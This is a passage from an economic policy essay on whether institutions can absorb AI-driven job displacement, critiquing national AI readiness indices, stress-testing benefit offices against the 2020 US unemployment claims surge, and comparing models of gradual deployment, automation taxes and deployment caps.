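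UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, instead has a Readiness Assessment Methodology that leads to a written report on one country and gives no rank. Levy Yeyati describes it as an attempt to give more room to inclusion, local needs and evidence that doesn't come in numbers. He also points out that the more closely an assessment fits one country's circumstances, the harder it is to compare with another country's. That would be inconvenient for a developer deciding between two countries, but one that has already chosen would probably learn more from a report than from a rank, because a report can describe the institution that is likely to struggle.

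### Adopting AI and absorbing its effects

A country can be good at taking up AI and bad at dealing with the results. Levy Yeyati separates the capacity to adopt AI from the capacity to adapt to the changes it brings. Adopting AI requires things like data, connectivity and skilled engineers, while adapting to it requires retraining, social protection and rules that officials can revise and enforce. He imagines a country with excellent digital infrastructure and capable officials but a rigid labour market and a weak safety net. It could start using AI right away but would have little to offer people who lost their jobs.

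Only the second capacity is about absorbing a deployment. In its own note, the IMF describes its index as focused on preparedness to adopt AI, whereas Levy Yeyati describes it as focused on resilience and thinks it measures the second capacity. The indicators support the IMF's description. Only two of the roughly 30 deal directly with people who lose their jobs. One covers social protection and the other covers policies such as retraining. With equal weights inside each part, the two make up about 4.5% of the score.

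The IMF's index gives a higher score to countries where individual firms set wages, because this helps firms adjust when they adopt AI. The IMF admits that central bargaining between unions and employers could also help by promoting retraining and protecting workers' rights. A government that weakened collective bargaining could therefore improve its score while making redundancy harder on workers.

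The resilience part of the Oxford Insights index comes closer. It covers how a government manages the social, economic and environmental problems of widespread AI use and prepares for new risks to safety and security. A country's resilience score can differ sharply from its overall rank. The United Arab Emirates ranks 19th overall but scores only 43 for resilience, while Kenya ranks 68th overall and scores 71, the 18th highest in the world. A developer worried about absorption should look at the resilience score first. But the score covers what a national government does about many kinds of risk and doesn't measure the capacity of any one office, so it doesn't show that Kenya's job centres could find work for more people than those in the Emirates.

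Levy Yeyati found a correlation of 0.93 between the IMF's scores and those in an earlier Oxford Insights edition, published before the change of question. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together. If the indices measured separate things, their scores should differ for many countries. He suggests that competent government and resilient institutions go together. A simpler explanation is that both indices mostly reflect the same general level of development.

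Indices with different subjects agree much less. *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), a peer-reviewed version of the study, reports average correlations of 33% to 47% between the main rankings, including some based on research output, commercial activity and respect for human rights. Estonia comes fifth in the IMF's index but 32nd in one from Tortoise Media that gives more weight to start-ups and investment. This disagreement is harmless if readers know what each index covers, but it becomes a problem when a company picks whichever ranking shows that its next market is "ready".

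Fast adoption can also make absorption harder, so a high adoption score is as much a forecast of more displaced workers to place as a sign of strength. In the earlier example of a region losing warehouse jobs to robots, employers displaced 1,500 packers a month and, in the slower case, the region could place 1,000 in new jobs. Suppose a programme to help firms adopt robots raises the number displaced to 2,000 a month. The region's adoption score would rise, but the number of people waiting for work would grow by 1,000 a month instead of 500.

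### How closely the scores follow income

Readiness scores follow national income closely. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) found a correlation of 0.91 between the IMF's scores and the logarithm of income per person. Squaring that gives 0.83, so income alone accounts for about 83% of the variation in scores between countries.

Levy Yeyati reports a weaker link. In his regressions, income and a marker for Latin America and the Caribbean together explain 43% of the variation in the IMF's scores and 39% in Oxford's. His data warrant some caution because his comparison of regions counts 308 countries for the IMF's index, which covers only 174 economies, so some must appear more than once. A study by Brik, cited in *Beyond headcount and human capital*, supports the stronger link. It found that AI readiness indices correlate closely with wealth and the quality of government, so users can't assume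 that the scores measure anything beyond income.

Mandon (2025) traces the pattern back much further in *Beyond the AI Divide*, a World Bank working paper. He tested 67 historical, political and economic measures to see which best predicted the IMF's 2023 scores. Life expectancy, higher education and the size of the economy in 1960 were among the strongest predictors. Countries with frequent coups and revolutions tended to have lower scores. A high score may therefore reflect the effects of universities founded decades ago, so a company cannot take it as proof that a government has been preparing for AI.

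The scores could still be right, because even a good measure of readiness would follow income to some extent. Rich countries can afford more ambulances and longer unemployment benefits. The scores also reflect more than income. After allowing for income, *Global Automation Atlas* still finds a correlation of 0.42 between the IMF's scores and its own estimates of countries' exposure to AI. Mandon predicts each country's score from the sophistication of its exports and research, then picks out the countries that exceed both the prediction and the typical score for their income group. His list includes Rwanda, Ghana, India, Malaysia and Kazakhstan. His case studies credit strategic investment and coherent policy, which is plausible, but a country can also exceed its prediction because of errors in the score or the prediction.

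The more serious problem is that higher income raises the load on institutions as well as their capacity. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) finds that the share of people who use AI tends to rise with income per person. In a hypothetical case, a rich region can find new jobs for 2,000 people a month while AI displaces 3,000, and a poor region can find jobs for 500 while AI displaces 200. Any index of resources would rank the rich region first, even though it is the only one where more people are left waiting for work each month. Judging whether an institution can absorb a deployment requires knowing both the institution's capacity and the size of the deployment, but all three indices leave out the size.

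### Checking scores against results

The most convincing evidence for an index would be that countries with high scores later coped better, but such evidence is scarce. The IMF's note describes checks on its source data and weights but none against later outcomes. *Beyond headcount and human capital* tests its predictions by leaving out one country at a time, which shows whether a pattern holds across countries in the same period. The paper acknowledges that this test can't establish whether a score predicts what happens in future years, and recommends comparing scores with independent outcomes such as productivity and the spread of AI through particular industries.

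It also cites Fan and Nguyen, who estimated how much working time people save with AI in different countries. They valued the savings at $2.7 trillion a year and found that income and regulatory readiness both predict how concentrated the savings are within a country. So at least one component of readiness is related to how people use AI. But this finding is about who benefits from AI, and it isn't evidence about whether anyone could handle its harms.

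France's rating from Oxford Insights is hard to reconcile with a recent survey of public servants. France ranks second overall in the index and scores 97 out of 100 for public sector adoption, the highest of the ten countries surveyed. Public First, a research firm, published the survey in February 2026 for the Center for Data Innovation, with sponsorship from Google. ITIF's *Over 70% of public servants worldwide use AI* (2026) describes the survey, in which 3,335 public servants answered questions about matters such as their enthusiasm, their support at work and the tools their employers had approved. Min (2026) reports for Euronews that France came last and that nearly half of the French respondents had never used AI at work.

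This is a single comparison, and the two sources measure different things. Oxford's score covers digital policy, trials of AI and online services, and a government can do well on all of these while a typical official never uses a chatbot. The survey relies on people's accounts of their own work, and its sponsor sells AI. The two also appeared within weeks of each other, so the comparison tests the index against current use, not its ability to predict later use. Still, if an index can differ this much from officials' experience of adoption, its main subject, there is little reason to trust it on absorption.

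A better test would use what has happened since 2018, when the Economist Intelligence Unit ranked its 25 countries. Employers have installed many robots since then, so a researcher could find regions in different countries that lost similar numbers of jobs to automation and compare how long the displaced workers spent out of work. If workers in high-scoring countries returned to work sooner than those in equally rich countries with low scores, the index would have measured something useful.

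Scores become less reliable when governments try to raise them, which Levy Yeyati calls investing "for the index". He reports anecdotal evidence that several Latin American governments published AI strategies, often in English, to be visible in rankings such as Oxford's, even though they had almost no money to carry them out. Oxford's score for policy capacity takes account of resources as well as plans, but some of its results still look odd. For example, Egypt scores 100 and Switzerland 39. Egypt may well have the more complete AI policy, but that doesn't mean its courts and job centres would cope better than Switzerland's with a sudden rise in cases.

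### What a developer can conclude from a score

A company can use low scores to spot basics that a country lacks. If few people in a country have social protection, a robot maker should expect displaced workers there to have little to live on, whatever the country's overall rank. The individual indicators are much more useful here than the total score. A company worried about warehouse jobs could look at social protection and retraining and ignore tariffs and telephone lines. It could also use the adoption scores as a rough guide to how soon customers will start buying, and therefore how soon displaced workers will need support.

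Small differences in score mean very little. The IMF gives Denmark 0.78 and the United States 0.77, but a slight change in survey answers or weights could reverse their order. Even a large difference doesn't show that a particular court, hospital or benefit office has spare capacity, and a national average can hide conditions in the region where most of the affected employers are.

A country is the wrong unit for assessing some releases. When an AI model finds flaws in widely used software, people in many countries have to repair them, and a high score for the developer's country does not help the others.

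No score on these scales can therefore justify a release date or prove that a delay is necessary. A developer that has used an index to find a likely weak point has to ask the institution concerned how many cases it handles now, how many more the product would bring and how quickly it could hire. A stress test uses these figures as inputs. Where jobs are at stake, the developer also needs to know how easily the workers could move to other work.

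## Testing whether one institution can carry the load

A stress test is a check of whether one institution could handle a specified surge in work. Country scores leave out the size of the deployment, whereas a stress test begins with it. Whoever runs the test, whether a labour ministry, a regulator or the developer, has five things to do:

1. Specify the surge: how many extra cases, of what kind, starting when and lasting how long.
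2. Measure how many cases the institution can handle in a normal week, how many it could handle in an emergency, and how long it could keep up the emergency pace.
3. Calculate the backlog, week by week, by subtracting the cases it can handle from the cases that arrive.
4. Estimate how long new capacity would take to build, including recruitment, training and software.
5. Fix the pass mark before seeing any results.

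An invented benefit office receives 8,000 claims a week and can process 10,000. With overtime and borrowed staff it can process 13,000, but only for eight weeks. If a deployment raises claims to 18,000 a week for twelve weeks, the backlog grows by 5,000 a week for the first eight weeks and by 8,000 a week for the next four, reaching 72,000. If the test is that nobody waits more than three weeks, the office fails near the end of the seventh week, while it is still working at its emergency pace. Once the surge ends, the office can clear only 2,000 old claims a week, so the queue lasts another 36 weeks. New staff who start in week 26 would shorten that by about 15 weeks, but they would arrive too late to lower the peak.

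By the same figures, the office could handle up to 14,500 claims a week for twelve weeks and stay within the three-week limit. With AI, this breaking point is often more useful than a pass or a fail, because nobody can predict the surge well. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, finds that most measures of exposure to AI cover only whether a machine could do a task, and ignore the economic, legal and social factors that determine how soon an employer will use one. It also finds that most theoretical models compare the economy before and after the change and skip the period in between. A tester can't get a weekly number of claims from either. It is easier to find the breaking point and then ask the developer whether its sales plans could push claims above it.

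The pass mark should be fixed early because a ministry that wants or dreads the product could otherwise choose a standard to suit the result. The mark should cover accuracy as well as speed, as the American experience of 2020 shows.

### Unemployment insurance in 2020

The pandemic was an unplanned stress test of US unemployment insurance, which the states run under federal supervision. *COVID-19* (2022), an audit by the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General, reports that people filed 11 million initial claims in 2019, or about 210,000 a week, and more than 101 million between 28 March 2020 and 14 March 2021, or about 2 million a week. The later figure includes claims under a new programme for self-employed people and others whom the regular scheme leaves out. Fraud also inflated it. The auditors traced 951 claims in 28 states to the few dozen cases of likely fraud or stolen identity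 in their sample.

Under the existing standard, states are supposed to send 87% of first unemployment payments within 14 or 21 days, depending on whether they impose a waiting week. In January 2020, only about 7% of recipients waited more than three weeks, according to NBC Chicago. States paid 67% of regular claimants on time from April to June and only 51% from July to September. Over the year to March 2021, 48 of the 53 state and territorial agencies missed the 87% standard, and at least 6.2 million people waited a month or more.

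Performance was worse in the second quarter of the surge than in the first, probably in part because the department counts a claim when it makes the first payment. A claim that had waited since April and was first paid in July lowered the July figure. On-time payments were therefore a late sign of the worst strain, and the number of unprocessed claims gives an earlier warning.

The number of claimants doesn't explain which states paid promptly. Louisiana paid 88% of about 418,000 claimants on time, while Hawaii paid 30% of about 192,000. In an earlier audit, the Department of Labor OIG (2021) blamed slow payments on outdated computer systems and staff shortages. Route Fifty's *Labor Department IG* (2021) reports that states with modern systems started new programmes "significantly faster". But states took an average of 50 days to make a first payment under the programme that extended benefits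 for people who had used up their normal entitlement. Even the $600 weekly supplement, a flat addition to existing benefits, took 25 days, according to CBS News.

States gained some of their emergency capacity by cutting back on safeguards against improper payments. Of the agencies that answered the auditors' survey, 77% had moved staff who normally look for such payments to processing claims, and 54% had temporarily suspended some of their safeguards. The federal government also let states suspend the survey that measures payment accuracy for three months. In California, Georgia, Kentucky and Michigan, the auditors estimated that 42.4% of the pandemic benefits they examined, by value, were improper, compared with 15.6% a year for those states' benefits before the pandemic. The reassignment of staff accounts for only part of this, because for its first nine months the programme for self-employed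 people relied on applicants' own word that they qualified.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated national fraud losses at $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of benefits paid. The Labor Department objected that the method probably overstated the total, and GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) acknowledges that nobody will ever know the full amount for certain. States had identified only $5.3 billion in fraudulent overpayments and recovered $1.2 billion. A test of speed alone would have rewarded states for dropping their fraud checks, and most states still missed the speed standard.

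Department of Labor OIG's *COVID-19* (2024), an audit of staffing, found two of the five steps missing. The department never set a standard for prompt payment under the temporary programmes, and it gave states money they could spend on more staff without measuring whether the extra staff were enough. Six states the auditors examined closely paid 70% of initial claims within 21 days.

### Repairs since 2020

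States have recovered slowly. *Building Resilience* (2025) reports that they made 61.2% of first payments on time in fiscal 2022 and 69.1% in fiscal 2023. *‘Worse Than I’ve Ever Seen’* (Rock, 2025) reports that New York made 64% on time in the first half of 2025 and that only six states were slower to start paying. An office that misses its pass mark in an ordinary year has failed the stress test even without a surge.

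Congress provided $2 billion in 2021 to repair unemployment insurance by preventing fraud, widening access and speeding up payment. It then cut hundreds of millions of dollars of this help to states in the 2023 debt ceiling deal, as Route Fifty's *Pandemic unemployment insurance fraud could have cost $135B, says government watchdog* (2023) reports. By September 2023, the Labor Department had not fully implemented 16 of the 26 improvements that GAO had recommended since 2018. Department of Labor OIG's *COVID-19* (2021) recommended that the department keep working with states on technology that could handle sudden spikes in claims. A third-party copy of federal audit records from May 2026 still lists that recommendation as open, though the official record may have changed since.

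Still, 2020 was an extreme test of speed, because lockdowns closed whole industries within days. AI is unlikely to produce unemployment claims that fast. A million extra claims in one week would be about five weeks' work at the 2019 rate, but the same million spread over five years would raise the yearly total by less than 2%. A deployment at that pace might barely strain benefit offices. The people who lost their jobs would still need new ones, and 2020 is a poor guide to how easily they would find them, because many employers recalled their workers when they reopened.

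### Counting the years of waiting

Suppose a million workers lose their jobs at once and the labour market can place 200,000 of them a year, on top of the people who change jobs in normal times. The queue shrinks steadily to zero over five years. It averages 500,000 people, so the total wait is 500,000 × 5, or 2.5 million person-years (one person-year is one person waiting for one year).

If the same million lose their jobs over five years, at 200,000 a year, placements keep up and almost no queue forms. In both cases the last worker starts a new job about five years after the rollout begins, but the slower rollout lets people keep earning in their old jobs until there are vacancies for them. Meanwhile, employers go without the savings and customers without the cheaper product, so anyone deciding on a delay must also estimate those losses.

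When N people lose their jobs at once and the market places c of them a year, the queue lasts N/c years and the total wait is

N² / 2c

Because N is squared, a sudden loss of half a million jobs causes a quarter as much waiting as a sudden loss of a million. Even crude staging is therefore valuable. If the million jobs are lost in five yearly steps of 200,000, each queue clears within the year, and total waiting falls from 2.5 million person-years to 500,000.

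The calculations so far assume that placement capacity is fixed. If it instead starts at 200,000 people a year and grows steadily by 50,000 a year, the market will have placed 200,000t + 25,000t² people after t years. It will have placed a million after about three and a half years, and the total wait after a sudden loss falls to 1.9 million person-years. The next table assumes that a government can double placements to 400,000 a year, but needs two years to do so.

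| Rollout | Placement capacity | Time until the last worker has a new job | Total wait, in person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, now | Stays at 200,000 | 5 years | 2.5 million |
| All at once, now | Doubles after two years | 3.5 years | 2.05 million |
| All at once, after a two-year delay | Stays at 200,000 | 7 years | 2.5 million |
| All at once, after a two-year delay | Doubles during the delay | 4.5 years | 1.25 million |
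| Gradual, matching placements | Stays at 200,000 | 5 years | Almost none |
| Gradual, matching placements | Doubles after two years | 3.5 years | Almost none |

A two-year delay in which nobody builds anything only postpones the queue. If the government uses the time to build, the delay halves the wait. A gradual rollout does better still, with almost no queue and an earlier finish, because a complete halt loses the 400,000 placements the market could have made during those two years. This comparison optimistically assumes that the government would build just as fast without a queue of unemployed people pressing it to act.

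Placement capacity can also shrink. Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025) quotes a US working paper on displaced workers with fairly low incomes. Training raised earnings by only a quarter less for workers from AI-exposed occupations than for those from less exposed ones. However, the gains came mostly from the recent years when employers were shortest of staff. A large wave of layoffs would tend to end such a shortage, so retraining might help least when the most people needed it. If placements fell to 100,000 a year, the original queue would last ten years and add up to 5 million person-years of waiting.

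### Who would wait longest

These sums treat all workers as equally easy to place. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) try to identify the workers who would find it hardest to move to a new job. They cover 356 occupations, which employ 95.9% of the US workforce, and use four measures for each: typical savings, how closely the skills match those in other occupations (with more weight on growing ones), how dense the local labour markets are, and the share of workers aged 55 or over. They put the measures on a common scale, average them with equal weights and rank the occupations by the average. A score of 0.18 means the average worker in an occupation is better placed than 18% of American workers. They then compare the scores with an existing estimate of how much of each occupation's work language models could affect.

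Most highly exposed workers are fairly well placed to adapt. Of the 37.1 million in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average scores for capacity to adapt, such as marketing managers and financial analysts. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce in the sample, are in the bottom quarter for that capacity. Most of them are office clerks and secretaries, including medical secretaries. This group's share of local employment is highest in college towns and state capitals such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois, where universities and government offices employ many clerical staff. It is below average in San Jose and Seattle. A company planning to sell office automation would learn more from testing the job centre in Springfield than from a national average.

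The 156,000 interviewers who decide whether people qualify for government programmes are in one of the poorly placed occupations. State benefit offices will be able to handle a larger surge in claims if they use AI to help these interviewers work faster. Replacing the interviewers with AI may leave the offices with fewer experienced people to call on when the software can't settle a claim.

Manning and Aguirre stress that the 6.1 million figure is not a forecast of job losses. It also depends on their cutoffs, because a ranking always has a bottom quarter, however easily the workers in it could find new jobs. If exposure and capacity to adapt were unrelated, about 6.25% of workers would be in both groups. The actual share is 4.2%, so the overlap is smaller than chance would produce, but that share doesn't measure how many of those workers would struggle.

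The study has other limits. It averages over everyone in an occupation, so a secretary with large savings gets the same score as one with none. It treats older workers as harder to place, in line with most research on past layoffs, but the payroll records discussed earlier show that the employment gap so far is among people aged 22 to 25. The evidence on past layoffs also comes mostly from times when other occupations were still hiring normally. Manning and Aguirre give the example of displaced clerks moving into child care. A few could move easily, but many moving at once would change the prospects of everyone in child care.

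### When job losses lead to more job losses

The queue calculation also assumes that the surge stays the size the tester chose. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) drops that assumption for the whole US economy. Each firm that replaces staff with AI saves money, but the people it lays off spend less. Other firms then sell less, their margins shrink, and they automate faster to cut costs. New kinds of work counteract this by absorbing some of the people who lost their jobs.

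The effect on spending could be large, because the best-paid fifth of Americans do between 47% and 65% of consumer spending and their jobs are among the most exposed to AI. If their incomes fell by 10%, total spending would fall by roughly 5% to 6.5%. Lenders would also face more defaults. In Chen's example, a borrower whose income is one and a half times their debt payments has a 2.1% chance of default in a year. A permanent 20% pay cut raises that chance to 18.1%.

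Chen gives a threshold for the growth rate of AI capability, above which the loop feeds on itself until wages' share of national income collapses, unless the government steps in:

g* = [(1 − βc) / βc] × f′ × [1 + ρ / (d × f′)]

Here β is how strongly firms automate in response to weak sales, c is the share of each extra dollar of wages that workers spend, f′ is how strongly AI progress leads directly to replacement, ρ is the rate at which new work appears, and d is the share of automatable tasks that firms have automated. Chen sets β at 0.30, c at 0.85 and f′ at 0.15. Without any new work, the threshold is (0.745 / 0.255) × 0.15, or about 0.44, which is growth of 44% a year. New work raises the threshold further.

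Chen simulates AI capability growing 5%, 20% and 40% a year and presents the 40% case as explosive, but all three rates are below the 44% threshold that the printed formula gives. The stability condition printed in the short proof also makes the economy more stable when AI replaces workers faster, although the text claims the opposite. There is no agreed unit for AI capability, so nobody could tell whether actual growth was above or below 44%. For these reasons, a finance ministry shouldn't use the threshold as an alarm.

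The simulations are more informative, mainly because they show which assumptions matter. Chen ran the model 2,000 times with different combinations of values. In the middle case new work absorbs the losses, but in about 14% of runs demand falls short by more than 30%. That 14% depends on the ranges Chen chose for the inputs, so it is not the probability of a crisis. Chen assumes that firms go from 10% to 90% of maximum automation in a little over two years, whereas adoption on the pattern of electricity would take decades. Chen also assumes that owners of capital spend only 15 cents of each extra dollar, although the studies Chen cites suggest 30 to 40 cents. Chen acknowledges that the low figure strengthens the loop, and that if the loop, the fast adoption and the concentrated spending are all removed, the model gives much the same modest effects as the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimates.

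Chen's estimates of how quickly governments can respond are easier to check against experience. Central banks can act within weeks or months, new transfer programmes take one to three years, and retraining takes three to ten. Existing unemployment insurance is supposed to respond with almost no delay, and by law a worker who loses a job can claim at once. But in the summer of 2020, nearly half of those who received a first payment had waited longer than the standard allows.

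## Weighing the cost of delay against the cost of haste

In the earlier example, a million people lose their jobs at once and only 200,000 a year can find new ones, so together they spend 2.5 million years waiting for work. A gradual rollout avoids nearly all of that waiting, but employers have fewer machines than they want for five years. Comparing the two losses requires expressing both in money.

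### The price of an idle year

Suppose a worker costs an employer $50,000 a year and a machine that does the same work costs $30,000. The employer saves $20,000 by switching. If the worker moves straight to another job worth $50,000, society gains $20,000 too, because it gets an extra $50,000 of work for the $30,000 spent on the machine. But if the worker has no other job, society has spent $30,000 on work that the idle worker could have done.

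Over the five years, the sudden rollout uses 2.5 million more machine-years than the gradual one, the same number as the years of waiting. At $30,000 per machine-year, the gradual rollout saves $75 billion. Workers keep $125 billion in wages and employers forgo $50 billion in savings, for the same net gain of $75 billion.

The saving shrinks if the machine produces more than the worker did, or if the worker values the free time. If each of these is worth $10,000 a year, going gradually saves only $25 billion. If they come to more than $30,000 together, it loses money. (For someone who hates being out of work, the free time may be worth less than nothing.)

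The $30,000 must count only the resources society uses to make and run the machine, which may be worth much less than its price. Most of a robot's price probably pays for parts and labour, but a large part of a software fee may be profit, which only moves money from the buyer to the developer. If running the software uses $4,000 worth of resources a year, going gradually saves at most $10 billion. So an idle year caused by software wastes less than one caused by a robot, though software may cause more idle years.

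A complete halt does much worse than a gradual rollout. In the earlier example, a two-year halt in which the government doubles the number of people it can place in new jobs cuts total waiting time from 2.05 million years to 1.25 million. It also saves two million machine-years, worth $60 billion. But nobody moves to a new job during the halt, which loses 1.2 million years of work in those jobs, also worth $60 billion at $50,000 a year. The halt therefore saves no money overall, while a gradual rollout that matched placements would save about $61 billion.

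Employers make the wasteful switch because wages don't fall far enough to stop them. A packer who would rather work for $29,000 than sit at home could in principle undercut the machine, but contracts, minimum wages and custom usually prevent this. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo make a similar point: automating the last tasks that firms choose to automate adds little to productivity but displaces workers, so they support an extra tax on automation. They also find that lower taxes on labour would raise employment, without making any machine more expensive.

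### When displaced workers cannot borrow

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) deliberately leaves out rigid wages. In its model, a firm that automates an occupation offers lower wages there, and workers leave voluntarily. Firms still automate too fast. Displaced workers can change occupations only occasionally, may spend time unemployed or retraining, and permanently lose some of their skill when they move. They also can't borrow against the higher wages they expect later.

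Suppose a little more automation lowers a displaced worker's income by $1,000 this year and raises it by $1,150 in five years. At 2% interest, the later sum is worth about $1,040 today, so anyone who valued money at the market rate would accept the trade. But a worker who is behind on the rent and can't borrow might give up $2,000 in five years to have $1,000 now. Firms discount their profits at the market rate and ignore how much more the worker values money today.

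In the simplest version of the model, cutting automation slightly can make displaced workers better off without hurting anyone else when

∫₀ᵀ e^(−ρt) × [u′(A_t) / u′(A_T) − u′(N_t) / u′(N_T)] × ΔA_t dt > 0

A_t and N_t are what displaced workers and other workers consume at time t, and u′ is the value of one more dollar to someone at that level of consumption. T is the date when displaced workers stop changing occupation, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and ΔA_t is the extra income displaced workers get from the cut. The bracketed term measures how much more urgently displaced workers need money before T than other workers do. If everyone could borrow freely, that term would be zero and the argument would no longer hold.

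To leave the other workers no worse off, the government must also support their wages by slowing the movement of displaced workers into their occupations. Beraja and Zorzi doubt that governments can do this well, so they leave it out of their numerical estimates, in which some people end up worse off.

They fit a fuller model to the United States from 1980, when 56% of workers had routine jobs. Without a tax, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years. The best policy slows this to 22 years by taxing investment in automation. The tax starts at about 5%, rises to about 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Displaced workers gain as much as if their consumption had risen by 0.80%, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%.

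The estimated gain is small, and it has changed a great deal. Beraja and Zorzi (2022), the working-paper version, put it at 4%, twenty times the published figure. The published version still concludes that firms automate too fast, and its alternative assumptions give gains of 0.19% to 0.29%. I would not read any of these figures as forecasts for AI, because the model is tuned to a wage gap that took 15 years to reach half its full size.

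A faster shock would probably make slowing down more valuable. When Beraja and Zorzi made the wage gap open faster than it did in the data, the gains from slowing down grew. But they expect the borrowing problem to matter more for cashiers and drivers than for people in better-paid language work, who can usually borrow. Recent graduates may be an exception because they have few savings.

### A tax that fades away

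Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, recommend a similar tax for a different reason. In their model the market wastes nothing, but an extra dollar is worth more to people whose trade is disappearing than to everyone else. Machines arrive in some kinds of job and get cheaper every year, which pulls wages there down to the cost of the machine. Workers leave those jobs at a steady rate. In simplified notation, the best tax on the machines at any moment is

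tax = Σ (W / M) × (V − 1) × E

where the sum runs over all kinds of job. W is the total wages of people still in that job, M is spending on the machines, V is the value to society of an extra dollar for those people compared with the average person, and E is the percentage by which their wages fall when the number of machines rises by 1%.

Suppose W equals M, V is 1.2 and E is 0.3. If we leave out the term for workers in other jobs, the tax is 1 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. Once half the workers have left and spending on machines has doubled, W is a quarter of M and the tax drops to 1.5%. The tax reaches zero when there are no workers left in the job to protect.

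Lehr and Restrepo apply the full formula to routine jobs in the United States from the mid-1980s, which only about 2.7% of workers left each year. The best tax on automation starts between 7% and 16%, depending on how well households can save and share risks. In the most cautious case, it starts at 7% and falls to 2.5% by 2010. Without the tax, automation makes displaced workers 1% to 3% worse off and other workers 8% better off. The tax makes displaced workers better off by 2 to 4 percentage points and reduces the other workers' gain by 1 to 2.

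When workers can save, the best policy holds automation back almost completely for about five years. Lehr and Restrepo compare this to announcing a technology in advance and committing to deploy it gradually. The delay helps because people know what is coming and can save or look for other work. A developer that held back a finished product without telling anyone would help them much less.

Protection can also last too long. Higher wages in a shrinking occupation give people less reason to leave it. When Lehr and Restrepo account for this, the tax fades faster and in some cases becomes a subsidy by 2020. Costinot and Werning (2023), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, likewise find that concern about inequality justifies some tax on robots, but that the right tax may fall as automation deepens, even while inequality grows.

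Slowing the use of machines has different effects from slowing their invention. A 5% tax adds $1,500 to the cost of a $30,000 machine, so it stops only purchases that would have saved the buyer less than $1,500. Slower invention makes every machine more expensive, including the most useful ones, and raises no revenue. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that if the technology for routine jobs had advanced 50% more slowly, welfare would have been 0.42% lower, even with no tax in place. In their model, faster invention always raises welfare when the best tax is in place, but without that tax it can lower welfare if workers are slow to change jobs and the technology improves quickly at the start.

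For job losses, then, this is an argument for slowing deployment while development continues, but against withholding a product, since that deprives the buyers who need it most. A developer could come closer to the effect of the tax by charging a high price at first and lowering it on a published schedule, although the developer would keep revenue that a government could have shared out.

### Waiting in order to learn

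In both models, people know what the machines will do. When they don't, waiting has option value, the benefit of being able to decide later with better information. Suppose a product is equally likely to be benign, bringing $10 billion a year for ten years, or harmful, costing $8 billion a year. The totals below are in billions of dollars and ignore interest.

| Decision | If benign | If harmful | Average |
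|---|---|---|---|
| Launch fully, with no way back | 100 | −80 | 10 |
| Wait a year and find out which it is | 90 | 0 | 45 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then launch | 90 | −72 | 9 |
| Run an irreversible trial at a tenth of full scale for a year, and find out | 91 | −8 | 41.5 |
| Launch fully, find out within a year, and withdraw the product if it is harmful | 100 | −8 | 46 |

Waiting a year is worth $35 billion more than an irreversible launch if the answer emerges in that time, and $1 billion less if it doesn't. If people can learn the answer only by using the product, the trial is far better than waiting. If the developer really can withdraw the product, launching immediately is slightly better than waiting or running the trial, which is why Collingridge put so much weight on reversible decisions.

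Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study an economy where many sectors can adopt a new technology that improves faster than the old one but might cause serious harm through misuse. People learn about the risk as time passes. A sector should adopt once the damage it would suffer falls below a threshold, which their online appendix gives as

L = α + (ρ − g_N) × [(α − e^(−q)) / (μλη) − e^(−q) / (ρ − g_O)]

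Here α is the output of the new technology per unit of quality, and e^(−q) is the quality of the old technology relative to the new. The old technology improves at rate g_O and the new one at rate g_N, and ρ is the discount rate. The parameter μ is the chance that the new technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly chance of disaster if it is, and η is the chance that a sector can't go back to the old technology after a disaster.

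Suppose a new technology is twice as good as the old one and improves by 3% a year, while the old one improves by 2%, and the discount rate is 5%. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance the new technology is dangerous. If it is, a disaster arrives at a rate of 4% a year, and a sector using the technology then has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a sector should adopt the technology if the yearly damage after a disaster would be less than about 1.67 times the sector's yearly output with it. If people later become more confident that the technology is safe, and the chance that it is dangerous falls to 25%, the threshold rises to about 2.67 and more sectors should adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman find that the best adoption path is gradual and typically speeds up.

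Faster progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. If the growth rate g_N is 4% instead of 3%, the first threshold falls from 1.67 to 1.33. A better technology produces more, but in this model it also does more damage when it goes wrong, and the damage keeps growing in any sector that can't return to the old technology.

Firms that don't bear all the damage adopt new technology too early. A single rule for every sector helps but usually isn't enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes the resulting policy as a tax on machine learning combined with limits for particular sectors. This argument mainly concerns products whose dangers are unknown, and it offers little guidance to a job centre dealing with a well-understood robot.

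The model's weak point is that time alone teaches people about the risk. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, let society learn both by waiting and by deploying. A firm chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale back down. It may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to gamble than society is, either because others suffer much of the harm or because it captures an outsized share of the gains. Their proposed rule is a cap that moves as evidence arrives:

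penalty at time t = 0 if the scale is at or below the cap, and unlimited if it is above

The regulator sets the cap at the level to which it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and knew only what it knows now. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the firm knows or exactly what it wants. They also prove that, of the rules with this guarantee, only the cap would never give a regulator reason to abandon it later. If a firm keen to expand stays below the cap, it is keeping its options open in case of bad news, and society benefits from that caution too.

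Their model can also cover readiness. A dangerous technology may become safe over time as governments write rules or researchers find remedies, and this happens more slowly when the technology is already in use on a large scale. A cap then gives institutions time to prepare, as well as allowing time for learning. But the model takes the rate of preparation as given, so it doesn't distinguish between a government that works hard during the delay and one that does nothing.

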